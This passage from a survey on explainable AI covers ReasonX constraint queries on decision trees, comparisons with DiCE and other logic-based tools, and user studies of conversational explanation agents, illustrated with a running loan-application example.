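| relax | The constraints with "above" and "below" shifted by a tiny amount, so that a lowest value exists |

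Developers write queries in Python, and ReasonX translates them into these operators. The first of the five questions would look roughly like this, with 0 for refusal and 1 for approval:

```
r.instance('F', features=[35, 10, 3], label=0)
r.instance('CE', label=1)
r.constraint('CE.income = F.income')
r.solveopt(project=['CE'])
```

Here F is Ana's real application and CE is an altered one that gets the loan. ReasonX evaluates the query in four steps:

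1. With inst, it finds three refusing paths for F and two approving paths for CE.
2. With cross, it joins each refusing path to each approving path and adds the user's constraints, which makes six combinations.
3. With sat, it discards five of them. Ana's own values fit only path E, and an income of 35 excludes path A for the altered application.
4. With π, it keeps only what the last combination implies for CE: an income of 35, at least 5 years in the job and a debt of at most 5.

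If Ana wants the smallest change, she can add a distance to minimise, and inf narrows the answer to 5 years and a debt of 5. ReasonX finds a minimum for each remaining combination separately, so without the condition on income it would give her two suggestions, one for each approving leaf.

An approved applicant with an income of 50 might ask how little extra debt would lead to a refusal. Path C requires a debt above 15, but there is no smallest number above 15. ReasonX's relax operator therefore changes the condition to "at least 15 plus a tiny amount", which was 0.01 in most of the experiments.

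The user's constraints can also relate features to each other, which DiCE's separate ranges cannot do. Ana could require her debt to be at most a tenth of her income. With her income fixed at 35, the answer would be at least 5 years in the job and a debt of at most 3.5. ReasonX could also take side effects into account if they are linear. For the lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance, a user could state that 30 per cent of any raise goes into the balance. ReasonX would then compute the smallest sufficient raise, 10,000 dollars, without trying one salary after another.

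Every operator returns another set of constraints, so a user can build on one answer in the next query. If Ana adds that she wants to keep her debt above 3, its range becomes "above 3 and at most 5". Her constraints accumulate until she withdraws them. This would suit a conversation well, although ReasonX recalculates everything after each change.

State and colleagues demonstrate the query about two models on the Adult data, which records whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. They split the data in half and trained a tree on each half, as if a developer had retrained the model. For a 61-year-old man with a predicted income of at most 50,000 dollars, they asked what would produce the higher class, without changes to his race, sex or type of employer and without lowering his age or education:

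| Tree | Capital gains that produce the higher class |
|---|---|
| First | Above 5,095.5 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5 |
| Second | Above 5,119 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,073.5 |
| Both | Same as the second |

A gain of 5,100 would therefore have worked only before the retraining. The nearest example for the first tree has a gain of 5,095.51. X-Agent's template would report this as "at least 5,095.51", which implies that 6,000 also works, but 6,000 is in neither range.

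This method requires both models to exist already, so Ana can't use it to find out whether her plan will still work after a future retraining.

### Comparison with DiCE

State and colleagues also compared ReasonX with DiCE on the Adult data. The model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so ReasonX had to query a surrogate tree. The surrogates had a depth of 3 to 5 and a fidelity of 92 to 95 per cent. For each of 100 people, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest example that each method found. They scaled every numerical feature so that its full range counted as 1, counted a changed category as 1, and added up the changes. The average distances were:

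| Features that had to stay fixed | ReasonX | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.82 to 1.04 |
| Working hours | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Race and sex | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.53 to 0.73 |

The ranges cover the three depths of surrogate tree for ReasonX and requests for two to five examples for DiCE. ReasonX was also faster in most cases. When race and sex had to stay fixed, ReasonX took 0.05 to 0.26 seconds to minimise this distance, while DiCE took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds. Extra constraints add little to ReasonX's running time because they only remove possibilities.

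However, DiCE found an example for all 100 people and ReasonX for only 96. More importantly, ReasonX measures the distance to the surrogate's threshold, and the comparison doesn't include how many of its nearest examples would also change XGBoost's prediction. Some probably would not, because the surrogate's threshold may be in the wrong place. The difference in distance is so large that much of it would probably remain after checking the examples against XGBoost, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

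### When "no answer" is wrong

ReasonX prints "No answer" when no combination of constraints is satisfiable. If the tree is only a surrogate for the lender's classifier, this result proves nothing about the classifier itself.

For the South German Credit data, for example, State and colleagues trained a separate surrogate around each applicant, and these surrogates agreed with the original model on 95 per cent of cases. Yet ReasonX found a change that would alter the prediction for only 65 per cent of applicants, even when the user set no constraints. State and colleagues attribute such failures to the artificial cases used for training. When these cases are too similar to the applicant, the original model gives them all the same class, and the surrogate can predict only that class. An agent that translated "No answer" into "nothing would get you the loan" could mislead roughly a third of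 these applicants.

Universal answers have a similar weakness. To estimate how well a rule from a surrogate holds for the original model, ReasonX draws 10,000 random points from the region the rule describes and runs the original model on them. For one rule about low incomes, the two models agreed on 99.82 per cent of the points. That is very good for a prediction, but about 18 points were counterexamples, so "always" would be false. The check works only when the rule fixes every categorical feature and limits every numerical one. It also samples the whole region evenly, including combinations of values that hardly any real person has.

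A query can also fail because the user set the confidence threshold too high. If Ana asks only for leaves where the estimated probability of approval is at least 95 per cent, "No answer" may mean that the leaves she could reach have lower probabilities. The agent should then lower the threshold and try again before telling her that she has no options.

Even when ReasonX finds the smallest change, its answer can be incomplete if some features take only whole numbers or categories. For these features, the solver returns one best combination and fixes its values. State and colleagues give the example of two whole numbers, each 0 or 1, that should be as close together as possible. ReasonX returns only 0 and 0, although 1 and 1 is equally good. If two changes to Ana's application were equally small, she might hear about only one. Queries for a whole region don't have to fix these values, so an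 agent could request the region first and minimise afterwards.

### Other logic-based methods

Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, use a different kind of logic, in which every feature is either true or false. They turn each path that leads to a refusal into a clause that excludes it. With the lender's four splits as features, the three refusing paths become three clauses:

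- income is under 40, or debt is at most 15 (from path C);
- income is at least 40, or years in the job are under 5, or debt is at most 5 (from path D);
- income is at least 40, or years in the job are at least 5 (from path E).

The lender approves an application exactly when it satisfies all three clauses, and Ana's fails the last one. A solver must keep these clauses but may drop facts about Ana. It searches for minimal correction subsets, which are sets of facts whose removal restores consistency, with no unnecessary fact included. One of Ana's two subsets contains only her income of under 40, and the other contains her short time in the job and her debt of more than 5. These match the two approving leaves.

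The same method could handle Ana's conditions. If she rules out a higher income, the program treats her income as a fact that the solver must keep, and only the second subset remains. If it must also keep her debt, no subset remains. The program needs one extra clause, because the other three allow a debt to be both at most 5 and above 15.

Boumazouza and colleagues tested the method on artificial Bayesian classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature into a probability:

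| Yes-or-no features | Clauses | Time to prepare the clauses | Counterfactuals per instance | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 0.03 seconds | 23 | 0.002 seconds |
| 20 | 27,122 | 4 minutes | 305 | 1.8 seconds |
| 25 | 684,847 | 3.8 days | 364 | 109 seconds |

A developer has to prepare the clauses only once per classifier. Still, a wait of nearly two minutes at 25 features is too long for a conversation, and a single numerical feature can require several yes-or-no features. An agent would also need to group or filter the results, because 364 suggestions are too many for a user to hear.

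Another approach is answer set programming, in which a developer writes rules for what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions. State and colleagues describe work by Bertossi that uses it to generate counterfactual examples based on a theory of actual causes. Users can add constraints to Bertossi's programs, but State and colleagues list no support for partly described instances or for several models. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) also uses answer set programming to produce several kinds of explanation, including sufficient reasons, for single trees and combinations of many trees. It notes that earlier logic-based work had difficulty listing every explanation for random forests.

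### How hard the questions are

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, treat a classifier like a database and design a language for querying it. The language works with partial instances, in which some features have no value. Its predicate AllPos is true if every way of filling in the missing values gives the positive class, and AllNeg does the same for the negative class. The two predicates correspond closely to "always" and "in no case".

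The loan officer's question about debts above 15 becomes an AllNeg check on a partial instance that fails both of the tree's debt tests and leaves everything else open. Ana's question about keeping her income and debt becomes an AllNeg check with only her years in the job left open. A program can run such a check on a decision tree by searching for an approving leaf that the known values allow. The running time grows only moderately with the size of the tree.

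Questions about the smallest or best explanation are harder. FOIL, an earlier query language, provably cannot express a query for the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, even when the model is a decision tree. Other queries can be expressed in FOIL but are very hard to answer. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, there is a fixed FOIL query on decision trees that is at least that hard.

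ExplAIner can express the smallest guarantee and avoids the worst of this difficulty by restricting how users combine conditions. A program can evaluate any fixed query in the language with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which determines whether a logical formula can be true. Computing a best explanation, rather than checking a statement, requires a number of calls that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Each call may still be slow, since some ExplAIner queries are NP-complete even on decision trees.

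These theorems are about models with yes-or-no features and don't predict actual waiting times. They do suggest that an agent could check a user's stated condition while the user waits, but might need a time limit when searching for the shortest possible answer.

### Putting the five questions to conversational agents

None of these logical tools is a conversational agent. Here is how far the documented operations of four agents go towards answering the five questions:

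| Question | Glass-Box | X-Agent | TalkToModel | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income stays at 35 | Yes, by excluding income | No | No | Has to work it out from the tree |
| Income and debt both stay | Reports that no answers are left | Can search over years in the job alone | No | Has to work it out from the tree |
| Everyone with a debt above 15 | No | No | Counts known applicants | Has to work it out from the tree |
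| Only the income is known | No | No | Counts known applicants | Asks for the missing values |
| Two models at once | No | No | No | No documented tool |

Glass-Box does best on Ana's first two questions, because users can exclude any set of features. With income and debt both excluded, it would immediately run out of answers. This proves that no answer exists if Glass-Box has checked every condition on the approving paths, though Sokol and Flach don't present it as a proof. Glass-Box can't answer the other three questions because it handles only one complete application and one tree at a time.

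Ana could ask X-Agent how to change the prediction by changing only her years in the job, the one feature left when her income and debt stay fixed. DiCE would find no such change, but that wouldn't prove that none exists. X-Agent comes closer to a universal answer when someone asks what kind of instance gets the same prediction. Nguyen and colleagues answer this question with Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the remaining features make no difference to the prediction. For an applicant with a debt of 20, it might well return "debt above 15".

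But Anchors finds its rules by running the model on generated cases, so the rules can have exceptions. When State and colleagues tested Anchors on the Adult data, its rules had an average precision of 89 to 93 per cent, depending on the confidence they required. ReasonX's rules reached 96 to 99 per cent, but it returned no rule for 8 to 30 per cent of people. Users of X-Agent also can't propose a rule of their own and ask whether it always holds.

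TalkToModel translates the loan officer's question about large debts into predict(filter(applicants, debt, 15, greater than)). It would reply that the model refuses 100 per cent of these applicants, but this figure would cover only those in the lender's records. For the question about someone who earns 35, it would give the share of recorded applicants with that income whom the model approves, but not the conditions that separate the approved applicants from the rest. The operations that Slack and colleagues list take a dataset as their argument, and none accepts a second model.

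ECHO's language model can retrieve a whole decision tree. The tree contains the answers to the first four questions, and a good language model could probably read them from five leaves. But no solver checks the model's reasoning, and the model missed a relevant change in the heart disease tree. If a loan officer knew only the applicant's income, ECHO would request the missing values instead of returning a region.

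State and colleagues have published two conversations that show what the missing agent might be like. In *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2023), a 35-year-old whose credit application failed learns that being ten years older would have helped. The applicant then asks how the model treats anyone aged 35 or less with the same profile who needs at least 10,000 euros. On learning that the model always rejects them, the applicant begins to suspect age discrimination. In the 2026 conversation, a developer asks which changes would reverse a refusal under two credit models at once. The answer is to give up a car lease and request between 8,000 and 10,000 euros.

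State and colleagues invented both conversations. ReasonX can compute the kind of information in them, but it can't process ordinary language, and State and colleagues list a language layer as future work.

### Language models as translators

A language model could provide that layer by writing the constraints and leaving the reasoning to the solver. The query for Ana's first question is only four lines, so writing it should be easier than much of what language models already do.

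The closest published system, *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026), uses a database instead of a solver. It is an interface for questions about an image classifier, such as which objects are necessary for the classifier to recognise a bedroom. Another program first computes logical explanations for many images, each a minimal set of objects sufficient for the prediction. GLARE stores these explanations, and a language model translates each question into SQL, a standard database query language. GLARE has 24 types of query, including ones that compare two classes or combine several objects.

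A version based on the language model Gemma 2 9B got the right result for 95.2 per cent of 500 test questions, compared with 74.4 per cent for a program that used fixed text patterns. The Gemma version scored 89.6 per cent on a different image collection with other object names, and 79.6 per cent on questions with spelling mistakes. The main test questions came from the same 24 templates as the training data, so users' own questions might well be harder.

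All of Gemma's queries in the main test ran without an error, so the 4.8 per cent that were wrong produced normal-looking answers to different questions. GLARE also counts over stored explanations, so "necessary for a bedroom" describes only the images in the database.

With a solver, a small mistake in translation can completely change the answer. Here are some mistakes that a language model could make with the lender's tree:

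| Question | Mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| If Ana's income stays under 40, what would work? | Writes "at most 40" | An income of exactly 40 with a debt of up to 15 |
| Can she get the loan with her present income and debt? | Leaves out the debt | Yes, with 5 years in the job and a debt of 5 |
| Can she get it without a higher income? | Also fixes her years in the job | No |
| Does the lender refuse everyone with a debt above 5? | Looks for a refused applicant instead of an approved one | Yes |

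Ana can notice the first two mistakes because the suggested changes break her own conditions. The last two are more dangerous because they produce short, plausible answers without an example that anyone could check. Both answers are wrong, since she could get the loan with 5 years in the job and a debt of 5, and the lender approves people with debts above 5 if they earn enough. The solver would have reached these answers by reasoning correctly from the wrong constraints.

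An agent can reduce this risk by repeating the constraints in words before it answers, preferably with fixed templates so that the language model's phrasing can't hide its mistake. For example, it could tell Ana, "I kept your income at 35 and your years in the job at 3, and found no debt that works." Ana would then see that the agent had fixed a feature she was willing to change. The agent should also check, without the tree, whether the user's conditions contradict each other. If they do, the solver will find no approved applicant whatever the classifier does, and the agent would wrongly report that the lender refuses everyone who meets those conditions.

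Skipping the solver would avoid translation mistakes but bring back reasoning errors. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked language models to make predictions from a few features and then to give counterfactuals for those predictions. The counterfactuals usually changed the prediction, but on average only 2.89 per cent were the smallest possible change. Even o3, whose counterfactuals always changed the prediction, overshot the threshold by an average of 16 to 50 per cent of the data's range, depending on the dataset. These models are now old, and the prompt didn't ask for the smallest change, but a refused applicant might not ask for it either, and a solver would always find it.

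The language model also has to report the solver's result when it contradicts the user. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) warns that language models tend to accept the assumptions in a question instead of checking them. In its example, a student asks why a course is not planned for semester 3. Semester 3 would be just as good, but a language model may invent a reason why it is not. The paper's system works on planning problems, not classifiers. It computes which constraints conflict, then gives them to the language model as a structured set of reasons to put into words.

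The same approach would help when Ana asks how much debt she has to pay off to get the loan. With her income and years in the job fixed, the solver finds that neither path to approval is possible. It can also identify the conflicting requirements, which are an income of at least 40 for path A and at least 5 years in the job for path B. Given these two reasons, the language model is much less likely to invent an amount, and Ana learns which of her assumptions was wrong.

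## Whether the answers help people

The person who asked may learn little from an agent's answer, or go on to make a worse decision, even when the answer is correct and accurately worded. Researchers have tested this in experiments that define success differently, from looking up a fact about a model to noticing when the model is wrong.

### Looking up an answer

The best-known result is about TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues asked 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with an open-source dashboard, which displays explanations as charts under several tabs. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. People could also answer "could not determine". The last column of this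 table multiplies the two before it:

| Group and tool | Questions completed | Correct, of those completed | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine-learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

People were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel, with a median of 76.3 seconds per question compared with 158.8 for the dashboard.

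The differences are large, but Slack and colleagues had built TalkToModel to answer questions like those in the experiment. Participants were looking up facts that both tools could provide, so the results show that asking is easier than searching through tabs, not that anyone understood the model better afterwards. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which required them to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features themselves.

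In an October 2026 preprint, Barbu and colleagues report a similar comparison between a newer agent and the same kind of dashboard. Both tools used the same decision tree for heart disease and the same methods for why, what-if and counterfactual questions, so only the interface differed. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation.

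When asked for a change that would alter a prediction, all five remaining participants gave a substantive answer with the chat agent, and four did with the dashboard. The difference was clearest when they were asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat agent. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most to the model as a whole, because the dashboard showed the two rankings side by side.

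Five people are too few to measure the size of an effect, but this confusion is consistent with the mistakes Slack and colleagues observed. Both teams used the same dashboard program, so part of chat's advantage may come from that program's layout.

Chat also caused an error of its own when one participant, asked what kind of model made the predictions, named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who thinks a language model makes the diagnosis can't sensibly judge how reliable it is. Participants typically rated the chat agent two points out of five higher than the other tool for ease of use and clarity, but no higher for trust. All three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined both.

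### Learning how the model behaves

A harder test is whether people can predict what the model will do once they no longer have help. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, gave this test to 200 people without specialist knowledge, using a model that predicts income. Participants guessed the model's predictions for a set of people, studied explanations of other cases, and then guessed again for the first set.

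One group chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window, while the other received all the answers at once in a written report. The questions covered which features mattered most, what changing one feature would do, and which conditions were enough to keep the prediction the same. The chat group understood the model significantly better by the end.

Nobody in this experiment typed a question, so the benefit can't have come from the system's ability to understand ordinary language. Choosing one question at a time and reading a short answer seems to have been enough to help people.

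The benefit may disappear when the alternative is also short and well organised. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They could see a model's prediction and charts of how each feature contributed to it. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

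Participants practised on 16 cases and saw how accurate the model's predictions and their own had been. During practice, half of them could question a language model that had access to the prediction model, while the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers about reading the charts. Everyone then predicted new cases without this help:

| Measure | Chat | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
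|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |
| Questions about the model's behavior answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong answered correctly | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. An experiment with about 21 people per group can reliably detect only a large difference, so Kruschel and colleagues are too confident in doubting that a larger sample would change this. Participants also made only modest use of the help, and because both groups had it, people may have beaten the model for other reasons. They may have known that few people cycle in a gale, or learned through practice where the model failed.

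Only part of this result applies to classifiers. The bicycle model predicts a number, so a counterfactual question about it would need a target number rather than another class. People could also improve on the model by adjusting its prediction slightly, whereas a loan officer can only accept or overrule a refusal. However, people have to interpret the same kinds of charts for a classifier that gives probabilities, so the comparison between chat and written guidance is still relevant.

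### Deciding when to follow the model

A loan officer who uses a classifier needs to know when to overrule it. In a study of this problem by He and colleagues, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first made their own decision on each application, then saw the model's prediction and could change their minds. The model was right 70 per cent of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. A second also had a dashboard, and a third had a chat agent operated with buttons and menus. A fourth had the same agent, with prompts about the features that had influenced each participant's own first decision. A fifth typed questions to an agent based on GPT-4. All the explanation tools covered the same five kinds of question: how a feature affects decisions in general, which features mattered most, which path a decision tree took, what smallest change would alter the prediction, and what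 the model would predict after a given change.

| Group | Correct final decisions | Agreed with the model | Corrected a mistake by following the model | Kept a correct decision when the model was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
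| Chat with prompts | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Following it when it was wrong, which is called over-reliance, largely cancelled out the benefit of following it when it was right. The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. Someone who copied every prediction would have been right 70 per cent of the time, more often than the average person in any group.

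The GPT-4 group did worst at keeping correct decisions, and significantly worse than the dashboard group. It was also significantly worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that mattered most to the model. The groups using the two button-based agents didn't differ significantly from the dashboard group on either measure.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do, and suggest that fluent answers strengthen it. This is plausible, but people's own trust ratings give it little support. Aishwarya (2023) reports in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis on the first four groups, that trust averaged 2.87 out of 5 without explanations and between 3.38 and 3.41 with each of the three explanation tools. Explanations raised trust, but their form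 made almost no difference. The GPT-4 group, which He and colleagues added as a follow-up, reported slightly lower trust than the other explanation groups, but the difference was not significant.

The GPT-4 agent therefore increased reliance without increasing stated trust. Its wording may be the reason, but people in this group, unlike the others, also had to type questions, and they spent the most time on the task. A fair test of wording would give people the same explanations in fluent and in plain language.

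The result also mostly concerns why questions and general questions. In Aishwarya's records of the two button-based agents, people often looked at feature importance and at how a feature affects decisions in general. They rarely used the counterfactual, what-if and decision-tree options, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether counterfactual answers cause over-reliance.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, report the same pattern among 57 people who checked alerts about attacks on drones. But the paper's averages, standard deviations and test statistics for reliance match those of He and colleagues to the last digit, even though the experiments had different tasks and different numbers of people and groups. Unless someone can explain the match, the drone results don't count as independent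 evidence.

### Asking what to change

Unlike a loan officer, Ana can't overrule the classifier. She risks spending two years following advice that doesn't work or doesn't suit her.

Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, studied this kind of advice with a chat agent for people at risk of heart disease. The agent uses DiCE to search for changes a patient could make that would lower the risk predicted by a neural network. A language model then turns the results into steps and gives reasons for them. If a user says a suggestion is impractical, the agent looks for another, which most of the agents built on DiCE can't do.

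The researchers asked 34 people to play the part of a patient and complete three tasks:

| Task | Completed successfully | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the predicted risk is high | 28 of 34 | 2 minutes |
| Find out how to lower it | 32 of 34 | 3 minutes |
| Find out what a particular change would do | 30 of 34 | 2 minutes |

These figures show that people without technical training can get answers to all three kinds of question. But the study had no comparison group, so the figures don't show that chat works better than a list of the same suggestions. The tasks also didn't test whether anyone could carry out the advice, or whether following it would lower a patient's actual risk and not just the predicted risk.

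The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19 per cent higher on the tasks than the 14 who had little or no experience. They also asked more follow-up questions, and 65 per cent of them used the charts to check the agent's suggestions, compared with 29 per cent of the novices.

The novices tended to accept any advice that sounded reasonable. Bhattacharya and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance, but they didn't test who would notice wrong advice. The two groups also reported similar levels of trust, so stated trust would have been a poor guide to how carefully a user checked the answers.

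### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can also misuse a correct explanation by drawing conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about a credit model to trace how this happens. Four treated feature relevance scores as instructions, assuming for example that a feature with a negative score needed a higher value. Seven assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original prediction. All nine ranked features by the steepness or shape of the curves that showed how the score varied with each feature.

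Showing people more explanations didn't reliably help. When Xuan and colleagues put all three kinds of explanation on one screen, participants often stayed with the one they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirming it. The first version of Explanation Navigator didn't reliably help either, because it never told users that the earlier conclusion was unfounded.

The later version first points out what the explanation on the screen can't show, then gives another that answers the question. To test it, Xuan and colleagues divided 316 people into six groups. Half the participants saw feature relevance scores and half saw curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note, another had a chat agent that pointed out the explanation's limits, and the third had the full agent.

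After studying two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without any chat agent. For six of the ten, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the results for the people who saw feature relevance scores:

| Group | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chat about limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
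| Full agent | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The full agent produced an even larger improvement for people who saw curves. Participants had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" every time, because that would have lowered their results on the answerable questions. Extra practice may explain part of the gain over the first group, which finished about six minutes sooner, but it can't explain much of the difference between the two chat groups, which took almost the same time.

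This is the best evidence so far that a conversation can correct a misunderstanding. Still, people who had used the full agent missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The experiment also didn't test whether they made better decisions afterward, or whether the first version would have produced some of the same improvement.

In more than three quarters of the questions they typed, people asked for something that the explanation on the screen could not provide. Among those looking at feature relevance scores, the most common such request was to know what the applicant could change, so an answer to a "why" question often leads to a counterfactual question.

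### Why the results differ

TalkToModel and the GPT-4 agent were tested on different tasks, so the good results for the first are compatible with the poor results for the second. TalkToModel's users had to find out what a model does, while He and colleagues' participants had to notice when a model was wrong. An accurate explanation may not help people notice errors. If an agent tells a loan officer that the classifier rejected an applicant because of low income, the officer learns why the applicant was rejected but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

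To spot a mistake, people need information that the model lacks or has misused. Participants in the bicycle experiment knew how weather affects cycling and could compare 16 predictions with what really happened. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had a tutorial and one practice example. That may be why the bicycle participants did better than the model and the others did worse, though the tasks also differ in many other ways.

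How much chat helps also depends on what it is compared with. Chat did better than a dashboard that people had to search and a report that presented everything at once. It had no clear advantage over He and colleagues' dashboard, which showed one explanation at a time, or over a short set of written answers. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from getting one relevant answer at a time, which an interface can provide without a conversation.

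The effect on time depends on the task. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues reviewed 48 user studies in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023) and found that interactive explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI but took longer. TalkToModel saved time because its users stopped once they had found a particular fact. Participants in the study by He and colleagues couldn't stop at that point because they had to look at two or more kinds of explanation for every application. The 2023 review also found conflicting results on overconfidence, so the disagreement began before agents based on large language models became common.

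Ratings alone can't show whether explanations help, because people often can't tell how well they have understood. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations, even though some groups recognised more than twice as many unanswerable questions as others. A developer relying on satisfaction surveys would have missed the full agent's main benefit.

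None of these experiments let people put symbolic counterfactual queries to a tool that could answer them exactly. Mindlin and colleagues' preset question about conditions that keep a prediction the same comes closest, along with the heart disease agent's ability to accept objections. So nobody has tested whether people understand an answer such as "any debt of at most 5, together with at least 5 years in the job". Ana might read it as two separate options. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews, all nine participants understood that the changes in a counterfactual explanation have to be made together, which is a little encouraging.
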